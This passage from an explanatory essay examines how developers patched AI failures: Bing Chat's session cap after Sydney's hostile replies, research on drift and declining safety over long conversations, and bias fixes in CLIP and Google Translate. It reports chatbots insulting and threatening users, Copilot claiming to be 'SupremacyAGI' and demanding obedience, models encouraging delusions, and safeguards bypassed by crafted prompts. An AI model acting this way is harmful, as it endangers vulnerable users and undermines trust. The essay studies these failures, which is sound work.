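The Associated Press found that the chatbot turned defensive "after just a handful of questions" about its past mistakes, well short of Microsoft's 15. The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* describes a user who asked the chatbot for its honest opinion of him and was told he was "a threat to my security and privacy". Fortune (2023) reports that the chatbot insisted the year was 2022 and told testers who corrected it to change their attitude. Such a dispute could arise in a short conversation, although Fortune doesn't give the number of turns.

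Search results are one possible reason. They entered the context along with the user's message, so they could introduce provocative material in the first turn. The chatbot that insulted O'Brien had complained about news coverage of its errors. A session cap does not prevent this, since the chatbot can find the same articles in each new session.

Still, longer conversations probably made the problem worse. The comparison with Hitler came in a long conversation that grew more hostile each time the reporter asked the chatbot to explain itself, while the Associated Press describes the short exchange only as defensive. But these are a few striking cases that journalists and users chose to publish. Measuring how much the risk rose with each turn would require counting hostile replies in conversations of every length, and only Microsoft had the logs.

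### Raising the limit

The cap of 5 lasted four days. Microsoft then raised the limits in small steps.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 |
| 28 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

My TechDecisions dates the first increase to the Tuesday after Microsoft introduced the cap. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) cites a tweet by Parakhin for the increase to 100 turns a day. He also confirmed the limit of eight turns per session. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) describes that limit as one of several changes Microsoft made without a press release or blog post.

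Microsoft treated the increases as trials. It tested the limit of 20 over a weekend in March "to see how things go", according to another vice president's tweet, quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat is testing 200 daily turns and 20 in-session turns*. OnMSFT (2023) reports that the new limit reached everyone by 28 March, so users could again have chats longer than the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first seen trouble. *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (Okemwa, 2023) reports the last step in the table, which allowed chats of 30 questions, twice that length.

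### What had changed by then

The most relevant change was a tagging system, which Microsoft introduced around 24 February. Parakhin had promised it would make Bing "less confused in longer conversations". Once it was running, he explained that it lets the model "disambiguate between different parts of the context", according to gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023). gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* reports that before the tagging system, the chatbot sometimes could not distinguish its own answers from search results and users' queries.

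A tag marks where a piece of text came from. Without tags, if the context contains the sentence "You have been lying to me," the model has to infer from the surrounding text whether the sentence came from the user, a web page or an earlier reply. Microsoft did not say whether it also trained the model to use the tags.

On this account, part of the cause lay outside the model, in how Microsoft's software assembled the context. Microsoft could fix that part without retraining the model, and the fix should help in chats of any length, so tagging is closer to a repair than the cap was. Tagging would not have done much about the mirroring, since a model can identify an angry message as the user's and still reply angrily. Parakhin called tagging a prerequisite for increasing the number of turns, but he published no measurements of how often the model confused its sources before and after the change.

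Microsoft also made the chatbot refuse certain topics. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, found a week after the cap that the chatbot politely ended the conversation when asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reports the same answer to "How are you?" and "What is Bing Chat?" These refusals worked from the first turn, so they covered short chats that the cap did not affect, but they also blocked small talk that had never been a problem. With these refusals in place, Roose's conversation would probably have ended by his sixth message, which asked how the chatbot felt about its rules.

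At the end of February, Microsoft released a new version of the chatbot, which it called version 96. According to Schwartz's *Microsoft Bing Chat launches quality improvements*, Parakhin said the two main improvements were far fewer cases in which Bing refused to reply for no apparent reason and fewer invented facts. From 1 March, users could also choose a tone, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2023). "Precise" gave short answers close to a web search, "Creative" gave longer and chattier ones, and "Balanced" lay between them. Users who wanted conversation could now choose it, while the default stayed more restrained. Gizmodo's *‘Dance, Bing, Dance’* found that strong restrictions remained even in Creative mode.

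Microsoft made other changes alongside the higher limits. On 13 March, in a tweet reproduced in Neowin's *Bing Chat daily turn limits expand to 150* (2023), Mehdi announced both the limit of 15 and a test of shorter, faster replies in Balanced mode. Shorter replies mean less of the chatbot's text builds up in the context. That month Microsoft also enlarged the context that Creative mode could take in, and its *Bing Preview Release Notes* (2023) lists longer conversations as one of the benefits. When Mehdi raised the limit to 10, he cited only "steady progress with quality of experience", in a tweet quoted in Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023).

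Raising the limit from 5 turns to 30 was in effect a gradual test of removing the cap. Parakhin wrote in early March, when the limit was 8, that it "seems to be holding up fine". But the test is weak evidence about the model, because Microsoft also changed the tags, refusals, tone and context size while raising the limit. A fair test would have allowed long chats with each of these changes switched off in turn. Microsoft did not describe the problem as solved. In its April account of the product, it still listed the turn limit as its answer to "conversational drift", its name for what happened in very long chats, and said it was looking at further approaches.

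### Complaints before the launch

When Microsoft raised the limit to 6, it explained in *The new Bing and Edge* that it had not foreseen the problem because long and intricate chats "are not something we would typically find with internal testing". Scott had gone further when speaking to Roose, calling such things "impossible to discover in the lab".

At least one user had reported very similar behaviour three months earlier. On 23 November 2022 Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot named Sydney that became rude after a comparison with a robot called Sophia. When Gupta warned that a report might follow, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes more of the exchange and saw in it all the same behaviour that had just come to light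 in Bing. Mollman notes that Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft did confirm that it had been testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India since late 2020.

Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, reports that the customer service representative on the forum did not seem to understand the complaint. Another user there wrote that the bot should be "removed or fixed completely". After the launch, Parakhin tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with no complaints of this kind. He later conceded that his team's analysis seemed to have overlooked a few.

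According to its April account, Microsoft began working with OpenAI in late summer 2022 to try to provoke harmful replies from GPT-4, and several rounds of similar tests on Bing itself followed before the preview. Its experts also wrote templates for harmful conversations, which a second chatbot acted out with Bing by playing the user. Testers can run a two-hour chat in a laboratory, but it is harder to know which chats to try because there are so many possibilities. Mehdi told NPR that Microsoft had not expected people to talk to a search engine for hours about personal matters. Its testers would therefore have had little reason to simulate such conversations.

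The complaint from India could have supplied the idea. It is also some evidence that the fault was not specific to one model. Microsoft described the feature in India as based on "earlier models", and if Gupta was using one of those, a similar failure later appeared in the product built on GPT-4. The two systems may have shared instructions or training data, or language models in general may behave badly in a quarrel. A single forum thread is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

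### What the cap cost users

Microsoft introduced the cap three days after Roose's conversation, when a retrained model would still have been weeks or months away. The cap was also easy to reverse because it was only a setting. Endicott reports in *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* that it accidentally dropped back to 6 for a short time in early March before Microsoft restored it. If most testers did find their answers within 5 turns, they lost almost nothing. The people it protected included anyone who might have taken seriously the chatbot's attacks on their character or marriage.

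The limit made longer tasks harder. Someone who spent five turns narrowing a list of laptops down to three couldn't open a new session by asking which of them had the best battery, because the chatbot no longer had the list. The user had to enter it again, along with every requirement from the earlier turns. Microsoft acknowledged within days that many testers wanted longer chats back to search more effectively. Okemwa made the same point about technical users who wanted to produce long, detailed texts, and thought that even 30 turns would not be enough for them.

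Some users complained about the other changes. Users in an OnMSFT report found the new replies less creative and more dismissive than those of a few weeks before. One described a problem and was told "that sucks". A higher turn limit would not have helped these users, because they no longer enjoyed the first few turns. Refusals also annoyed users. Parakhin later reported cutting unexplained endings of conversations to less than a third in the worst category, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

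By September 2023 the cap had largely lost its original purpose. "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously," Parakhin wrote in a message that Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reproduces. In February about one conversation in a hundred had run to 50 messages, so long chats had apparently become rarer. Perhaps the novelty had worn off, or the chatbot now ended the strangest conversations itself. Parakhin said the limit served mainly to slow down bots and to remind people to start a new conversation when they changed the subject. He said Microsoft could have detected a change of subject automatically, but this would have required an extra call to a model and slowed the replies.

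## Long conversations after Bing

Later chatbots let people talk for hundreds of messages, so the transfer test can be applied to Microsoft's session cap by checking whether the weakness it hid reappears in products without a cap. It did reappear, but researchers have found at least three faults where Microsoft described one. As a chat gets longer, a model can lose track of the task, drift from the character its developer trained it to have, or become less safe. Limiting the number of turns helps with each fault to a different degree.

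### Copilot in February 2024

A year after the cap, users again posted disturbing replies from a Microsoft chatbot, by then called Copilot. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder and asked for no emojis because they caused "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, used three more and then wrote that it didn't care whether the user lived or died. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked it whether he should "end it all". Copilot first encouraged him to live, then suggested that he might have nothing to live for.

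Microsoft said the replies came from a small number of prompts that users had deliberately written to get around its safety systems. It strengthened its filters to detect and block such prompts. But Colin Fraser said he had done nothing sneaky. Microsoft's explanation better fits another prompt, reproduced by Neowin, in which the user complained about being legally required to worship the chatbot and asked to call it Bing. Copilot answered as "SupremacyAGI" and demanded obedience.

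That answer followed a single message, so no cap on turns could have prevented it. The emoji exchange appears to have been short too, so the feedback that built up over dozens of turns in Roose's chat may need only a few sentences to develop. Microsoft's new input filter was another symptom patch, and it could help only with prompts it recognised.

### Losing track of the task

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well models do a task when the user explains it bit by bit. They took 600 instructions for jobs such as writing code, querying a database and solving school maths problems, and split each into pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

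In one of their examples, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He needs 5 hours to reach 60, because 8 melt each hour and only 12 remain. The split version mentions the melting last, so a model that answers before then will get 3 hours and have to abandon that answer when the final piece arrives.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average scores were 39% lower when the instruction was spread over a conversation than when the model got it all at once. The models had not lost much ability, since their scores in the best runs fell by only 16%. But the gap between good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled. Models guessed at missing details, offered full solutions too early and then relied on them. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

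The researchers also tried repeating the user's earlier messages, on four of the six tasks.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini score | GPT-4o score |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of the pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

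The second and last rows are the most useful for judging whether a restart helps. In both, the model ends up with a complete list of the pieces, but in the last row it also has the old conversation, including its own wrong attempts. With that extra text, GPT-4o scored about 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini about 18 points lower. So when a conversation has gone wrong, clearing the context should help, provided the user restates everything. The retyping that annoyed Bing's users probably improved the answers they got.

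A cap of five turns would not have prevented the problem. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the decline appeared as soon as the researchers split an instruction into two pieces. The decline depends more on how the user delivers the information than on the length of the chat.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis, attributing the drop to a gap between what users intend and what models take them to mean. They report a method that substantially reduces it. The two accounts are similar, since Laban and Hayashi also found that the models kept most of their ability. All these scores come from conversations with simulated users, and the 15 models date from early 2025 or before.

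### Drifting from the assistant's character

A model can retain every detail of a task and still stop behaving like the assistant its developer trained. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), one of several recent papers on this drift, cites an earlier experiment in which a Llama 2 model moved significantly away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself.

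Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure the drift inside the model. They recorded the activations of three openly available models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. Activations are the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it produces text. Each model answered questions while playing 275 characters, from a reviewer to a ghost, and answered the same questions as the ordinary assistant. The researchers subtracted the characters' average activations from the ordinary assistant's average to get a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. A later reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual character.

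The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their assistant persona when discussing coding or writing, but drifted much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. They drifted most after a user pressed them to reflect on their own nature or disclosed emotional distress, while practical requests kept them in the persona.

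This matches Roose's chat with Bing, which turned strange after he asked about a shadow self and returned to normal when he asked about a rake.

Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where it was before. Long chats may then be risky mainly because they give people more time to arrive at the kind of message that causes drift, and a turn limit would work by limiting that time. The two effects are hard to separate, because what a user writes in the 15th message depends on the 14 replies before it. Earlier messages may also have mattered in Roose's chat, where the question about the rake brought the chatbot back to normal only briefly.

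Drift does not always cause harm, since a model playing an angel is about as far from the assistant as one playing a demon. But replies at the assistant's end of the axis were very rarely harmful, and models further from it answered harmful questions more often. The correlation was moderate, at 0.39–0.52.

To hold a model in place, the researchers limited its activations during the conversation:

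h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest position allowed on that axis. Suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 5. If a reply is at position 2, the formula adds 3 units along *v* to bring it up to 5. If the reply is at 8, the formula changes nothing. On 1,100 prompts that told Qwen or Llama to adopt a harmful character, applying the formula cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability.

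The method fails the removal test because the weights stay the same and the drift can return once the limit is removed. But it handles neighbouring inputs much better than Microsoft's cap. It restricts how far the model can drift, lets the user keep talking, and doesn't require anyone to list forbidden subjects in advance.

### Safety behaviour in very long chats

OpenAI acknowledged the third fault in August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

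OpenAI said it was strengthening the safeguards for long conversations and researching how to make them work across separate chats. The classifiers that block harmful content sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, so OpenAI planned to adjust them. It also planned to update GPT-5 to calm users who were losing touch with reality.

The danger here was that ChatGPT would go along with its users, whereas Bing's chatbot had quarrelled with them. Both problems could arise from a model mirroring its user, since a model that turns hostile with an angry user may also come to share a despairing user's outlook.

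Independent tests support OpenAI's admission. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that open models gave safe replies 85–100% of the time on the first turn. As the simulated pressure continued, the rate fell to as low as 15% in the longest conversations. This worst result came under deliberate pressure and doesn't describe an ordinary long chat, but it shows that a safe first answer doesn't guarantee safe later ones.

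For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected real chats from 18 people who had reported delusions or other psychological harm connected with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. They gave newer models short stretches of these transcripts, each ending with a user's message, and had another model judge the next reply for 16 kinds of behaviour. When they put 350 earlier messages before a stretch, the models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%.

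The researchers adjusted for how often each behaviour had already occurred in the conversation, in case the model was only imitating its earlier bad replies. After this adjustment, another 100 messages still raised the rate of replies that supported delusions by about 4 percentage points and the rate of replies that suggested a personal bond by about 6. The rate of replies that discouraged harm fell by about 4 points. Flattery and active help with harm did not change measurably. Imitation therefore does not fully explain the effect of longer conversations, at least for some of these behaviours.

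Newer models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 supported delusions in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o on the same transcripts. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 64.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested a personal bond in 27.0% of replies, twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

An important weakness of the design is that each model had to continue a conversation that another model had already led astray, and it might never have reached that point by itself. On the other hand, GPT-4o behaved considerably better in the test than it had in the original chats. Moore and colleagues suspect that parts of the real product, such as its memory of other conversations, made its behavior worse. If so, the test understates the problem.

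In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) let each model write its own side of the conversation. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who moved from odd experiences into psychosis. Four trained psychology students rated whether each reply treated the situation as a possible mental health problem.

| Model | First day it did so | First day of a stable response | First advice to step back from the chatbot |
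|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 21 | never |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 25 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | never | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | never | never | never |

Most of these models became more alert as the user's condition worsened, rather than starting out safe and then declining, and they differed in how long this took. The messages grew more alarming as the chat grew longer, so the test can't separate the effect of length from that of content, and each model was tested in only one conversation. But the test does show a drawback of short sessions, since a chatbot that starts afresh every five turns would see only a small part of the deterioration.

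### New limits on length and time

Companies have again imposed various limits, though mostly not for Microsoft's reason. Fortune (2025) reports that Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, was sued several times for allegedly endangering children. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit as the deadline approached. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms that the ban took effect on 25 November.

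In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Character.AI mentioned concern about how open-ended chats might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It did not present the ban as a remedy for a faulty model. The harm could come from the relationship itself, which better training might make even more absorbing. The interim limit would have done little about drift, since Roose's entire conversation took two hours. The ban does prevent drift for these users, but it also removes any benefits they could get from open-ended chat.

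ChatGPT's reminders to take a break during very long sessions also address heavy use. Dismissing a reminder leaves the context unchanged, so the next reply is no safer than it would have been. If the user leaves and later reopens the same chat, the old messages remain. OpenAI's posts from 2025 mention the reminders but give no figures on how many people stop or benefit.

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the feature is for extreme cases in which a user persists with abuse or harmful requests after several refusals. Anthropic developed it mainly in case the models have welfare worth protecting, which the company is highly uncertain about. The user can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message, so the feature limits the model's exposure to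 abuse more than it restricts users' requests.

Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk. In Sterna and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on day 30 without answering a user who was by then deep in simulated psychosis. This may have broken the instruction, depending on how dangerous the last message was, and the user was hardly the abusive kind for whom Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end chats.

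### Training models for long conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports on the promised work. More than 170 clinicians contributed to new post-training by writing ideal answers and rating the model's replies. On over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's policy rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI also assembled a new set of long, difficult conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them.

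In everyday use, replies about self-harm that fell short of the policy became about 65% less common. The drop can't all be attributed to training, because OpenAI introduced other safeguards at the same time and had begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. The test scores are better evidence about the model itself, although OpenAI designed the tests and set the standard for a good answer.

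Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported another large gain in long chats, with safe responses improving by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gives no starting rates, but a rate that rose by half must have started at two thirds or less, since it can't exceed 100%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the rate started at half or less. So the earlier version had failed at least a third of the self-harm cases in this test, after OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability on a different one. The two results are compatible, because in the new cases earlier messages changed the meaning of a later request. But they show how much a reliability figure depends on which long conversations the developer thinks to include.

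The same update addresses a problem caused by restarting a chat. If someone describes a plan to hurt another person, then opens a new conversation and asks an innocent-sounding question, the model no longer has the plan in its context. OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" of such moments, which ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time, whereas Microsoft had removed earlier conversation to make Bing safer. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for self-harm.

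The summaries are a layer around the model, so they would fail a removal test, but OpenAI also trained the model to use them. Other work relies on the surrounding layer alone. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusional language increased over repeated exchanges with a chatbot. It also reports that adjusting the replies as the conversation became riskier reduced the increase.

### Long sessions with the models of 2026

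OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests in which a user's intent to commit self-harm or violence is apparent only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI reports significant gains over earlier models on all of these tests. It also tested the model against automated attackers that could adapt to each answer over many turns. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training, and it switched off the product's other safeguards, so the improvement it found came from the model itself.

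The scoring for those attacks is strict, because the model has to withstand every attempt in a series. If it had an independent 99% chance of resisting each attempt, it would withstand a series of 50 only about 61% of the time. A model can therefore be much safer in a typical long chat and still fail against someone who keeps trying.

Anthropic's results in tests over several turns have mostly held steady. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour in these tests as in line with Opus 4.8. It also reported that the later Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic did find some progress in timing, as Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation than previous models did.

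Anthropic also tests its models with and without the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website. For Opus 5, the instructions improved the handling of harmful requests in both short and longer conversations. Some of the website's safety therefore comes from text that Anthropic could delete, and companies that build on the model without that text don't get it. In June, Anthropic found that replies about suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects with Claude Fable 5. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt and said it was working on a fix in the training of future models.

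In the longest sessions, models now work without a person typing. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught, much as Microsoft's tests had missed the problems in Bing's long chats. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access with monitoring.

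## Experiments on what a repair reaches and what it leaves behind

OpenAI strengthened that model and its safeguards at the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. They can't separate the effects of Microsoft's fixes to Bing Chat either. Researchers running an experiment can change one thing and keep the rest of the system fixed, or try several fixes on the same failure. They mostly use small or old models, which they can download and alter, so the percentages they report don't describe current products. But their experiments reveal side effects that product announcements rarely mention.

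### Adding a word to CLIP's labels

Google's fix was to remove "gorilla" from a label set. OpenAI researchers tested the effect of adding a label when they audited CLIP, the model that DALL-E 2 later used to interpret prompts. Users can type any labels into CLIP, which has no fixed set, and it measures how closely a photo matches each one.

In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had CLIP classify 10,000 photos of faces using 21 labels. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender. The others were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP assigned a non-human label to 4.9% of the photos. The rate was 14.4% for photos of Black people, 7.6% for Indian people, 5.5% for white people and zero for East Asian people. CLIP assigned crime labels in a different pattern, at 24.9% for white people, 24.4% for Indian people and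 16.4% for Black people, so an audit of only one of these two groups of labels would have given a misleading picture of the other.

People under 20 received the offensive labels most often, so the researchers added the label "child" and ran the test again.

| Age | Crime or non-human label, original labels | Crime or non-human label, with "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
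| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The new word helped because the probabilities of all the labels must add up to 100%, so a label that scores high lowers the rest. To turn similarity scores into probabilities, the usual method multiplies each score by 100, takes the exponential and divides by the total. A lead of 0.01 in similarity then makes a label about 2.7 times as probable. Suppose, with invented scores, that a photo of a toddler scores 0.22 for "animal" and 0.21 for "white woman", and that no other label comes close. "Animal" then gets the highest probability, 73%. If the developer adds "child" and it scores 0.25, "child" gets 94% and "animal" drops to 5%, although the similarity between the photo and "animal" is still 0.22.

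Adding "child" is therefore a symptom patch, and removing the word would bring the old errors back. The age groups also serve as a neighbour test. The patch removed most of the offensive labels for small children, half of those for teenagers and almost none for adults. Agarwal and colleagues don't break down the second run by race, but since the rates for adults barely changed, the gap between Black and white adults probably didn't change much either.

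The audit doesn't show how often deleting "gorilla" would merely bring up "chimpanzee" instead, because it counts the four non-human labels together.

The same researchers also tested thresholds, using CLIP to assign occupations from a list of 300 to photos of members of the US Congress. When they kept only labels with a probability of at least 4%, the top labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the threshold to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A high threshold hides these associations but leaves them in the scores, so a photo search that ranks pictures by score, with no threshold, could still put women first for "housekeeper".

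### More training data and the word "criminal"

People usually propose repairing the cause with more training data. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of doing so on 14 openly available models built like CLIP. Some were trained on 400 million captioned pictures and others, with the same design, on 2 billion. The researchers showed each model 597 studio portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts, and offered the seven offensive labels from OpenAI's audit but only one acceptable label, "human being".

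The ape errors did fall as the data grew, as their summary states, but the models almost never made those errors on these portraits even with the smaller dataset, and the largest fall for any group was 1.8 percentage points. Other labels changed much more. In the biggest design, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 12% to 77%, and the share of Latino men from 2% to 71%. In the two smaller designs, the share fell for both groups. In one, it fell from 89% to 49% for Black men.

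The results for "criminal" look different next to those for the other labels. This is how the biggest design changed when the data grew from 400 million to 2 billion pictures, in percentage points:

| Group | "human being" | "criminal" | "suspicious person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +1 | +63 | −65 |
| Latino men | +6 | +69 | −75 |
| White men | −2 | +54 | −52 |
| Asian men | +50 | +29 | −79 |
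| Black women | −15 | +20 | −5 |
| Latina women | −41 | +36 | +5 |
| White women | −56 | +21 | +34 |
| Asian women | +11 | +7 | −18 |

For Black men, the insulting label "criminal" almost exactly replaced another, "suspicious person", and the share of correct labels hardly changed. A developer who tracked only one of the two insults would have seen a large deterioration or a large improvement, depending on which one. The clearest deterioration was for white and Latina women, many of whom were no longer labeled "human being". In one of the smaller designs, substitution between the same two insults produced an apparent success for Black women, as "criminal" fell by about 70 points but "suspicious person" rose by 62.

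Birhane and colleagues warn that a different choice of labels or wording could easily reverse their results. Accepting only the label "human being" probably made the models look worse, since few people would caption a portrait that way. The models are also small by current standards, with 150 to 430 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The experiment shows that a developer can use five times as much training data and still not know which errors will shrink, but it doesn't show that more data makes classifiers more racist in general.

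### Making errors equal by making more of them

*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) tested three fixes that leave the trained network as it is. One of them, Bias Prompts, takes the numbers that represent a label such as "criminal" and removes the part that distinguishes male from female words, or one race from another. It doesn't change the numbers that represent the photo. The label should then match photos of men and women equally well.

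The researchers report the imbalance between groups as a skew. A skew of 0 means that two groups receive a label equally often, and 0.5 means that one group receives it 50% more often than the other. They also count how many photos receive a crime label at all. These are the results for two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP on portraits from the same collection that OpenAI had used:

| | Gender skew | Race skew | Photos with a crime label |
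|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP, no fix | 1.19 | 1.81 | 8% |
| Smaller CLIP, Bias Prompts | 0.11 | 2.95 | 28% |
| Larger CLIP, no fix | 0.23 | 5.28 | 13% |
| Larger CLIP, Bias Prompts | 1.09 | 0.98 | 30% |

In the smaller model, the fix almost eliminated the gender skew. A developer could report this as a 91% reduction in bias, but crime labels became more than three times as common. If the two genders were equally numerous, the figures imply that the rates rose from about 5% and 11% to about 27% and 30%. The genders became nearly equal because both received crime labels more often. The race skew also grew. In the larger model, the fix had the opposite effect on both skews, so testing it on the small model would have misled a developer who then installed it on the large one.

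Al Sahili and colleagues recommend reporting how often a harm occurs as well as how unequal it is, and these results support this recommendation. Their figures for some other stereotypes are less reliable, because a few entries are identical across different models, probably through copying errors.

The audits also produced different results for the same kinds of model. OpenAI found non-human labels on 4.9% of faces with the larger CLIP, while Al Sahili and colleagues found them on 0%. Increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion pictures sharply raised the rate of "criminal" labels in Birhane's largest design, but in the 2025 audit the rate of crime labels for that design was 3% at both sizes. The audits used different labels, wording and scoring, and Birhane's also used different photos. A near-zero rate of ape errors on one test is therefore weak evidence of a repair.

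Deleting an offensive word from a system's labels always makes that word disappear, so its disappearance doesn't show whether people are better off. To find that out, the developer has to count the correct labels for each group and every other insult the system could still produce. Google Photos could leave a photo unlabelled instead of choosing the next-best word, as these classifiers had to, which made its deletion safer for users.

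### The same pronouns in another language

Google Translate had translated a gender-neutral Turkish sentence about a soldier as "he's a soldier". In December 2018 Google began to show both a feminine and a masculine translation for gender-neutral Turkish sentences. This fix shows how a repair can be limited to the cases its developers built it for. It relied on a detector trained to spot such sentences in Turkish, so translations from Hungarian, which also has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", did not change.

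Google later replaced the detector with a step that rewrites an English translation in the other gender. Johnson's *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (2020), a post on Google's research blog, announced that this also worked for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. But in March 2021 the historian Dora Vargha posted a screenshot of the software's translation of a Hungarian passage. It used "she" for the person who was beautiful, washed the dishes and cooked, and "he" for the person who was clever, taught and made a lot of money.

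The likely reason is that Google offered the two versions for single sentences, and Vargha had entered many at once. Showing alternatives is much harder for longer texts. Ten sentences about ten different people have 1,024 possible combinations of "he" and "she", and the Hungarian doesn't indicate whether the sentences concern ten people or one. Both of Google's methods worked around the translation model's tendency to favor one pronoun, and that tendency reappeared wherever the extra step didn't run.

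### Gender that remained in word vectors

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested a fix that changed how software represented words internally, rather than changing its output. Language software of the time represented each word as a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, and words used in similar contexts had similar vectors. Earlier researchers had found a direction in these vectors that separates "he" from "she", and had subtracted each gender-neutral word's component along it. This left "nurse" no closer to "she" than to "he", so by that measure the bias was gone.

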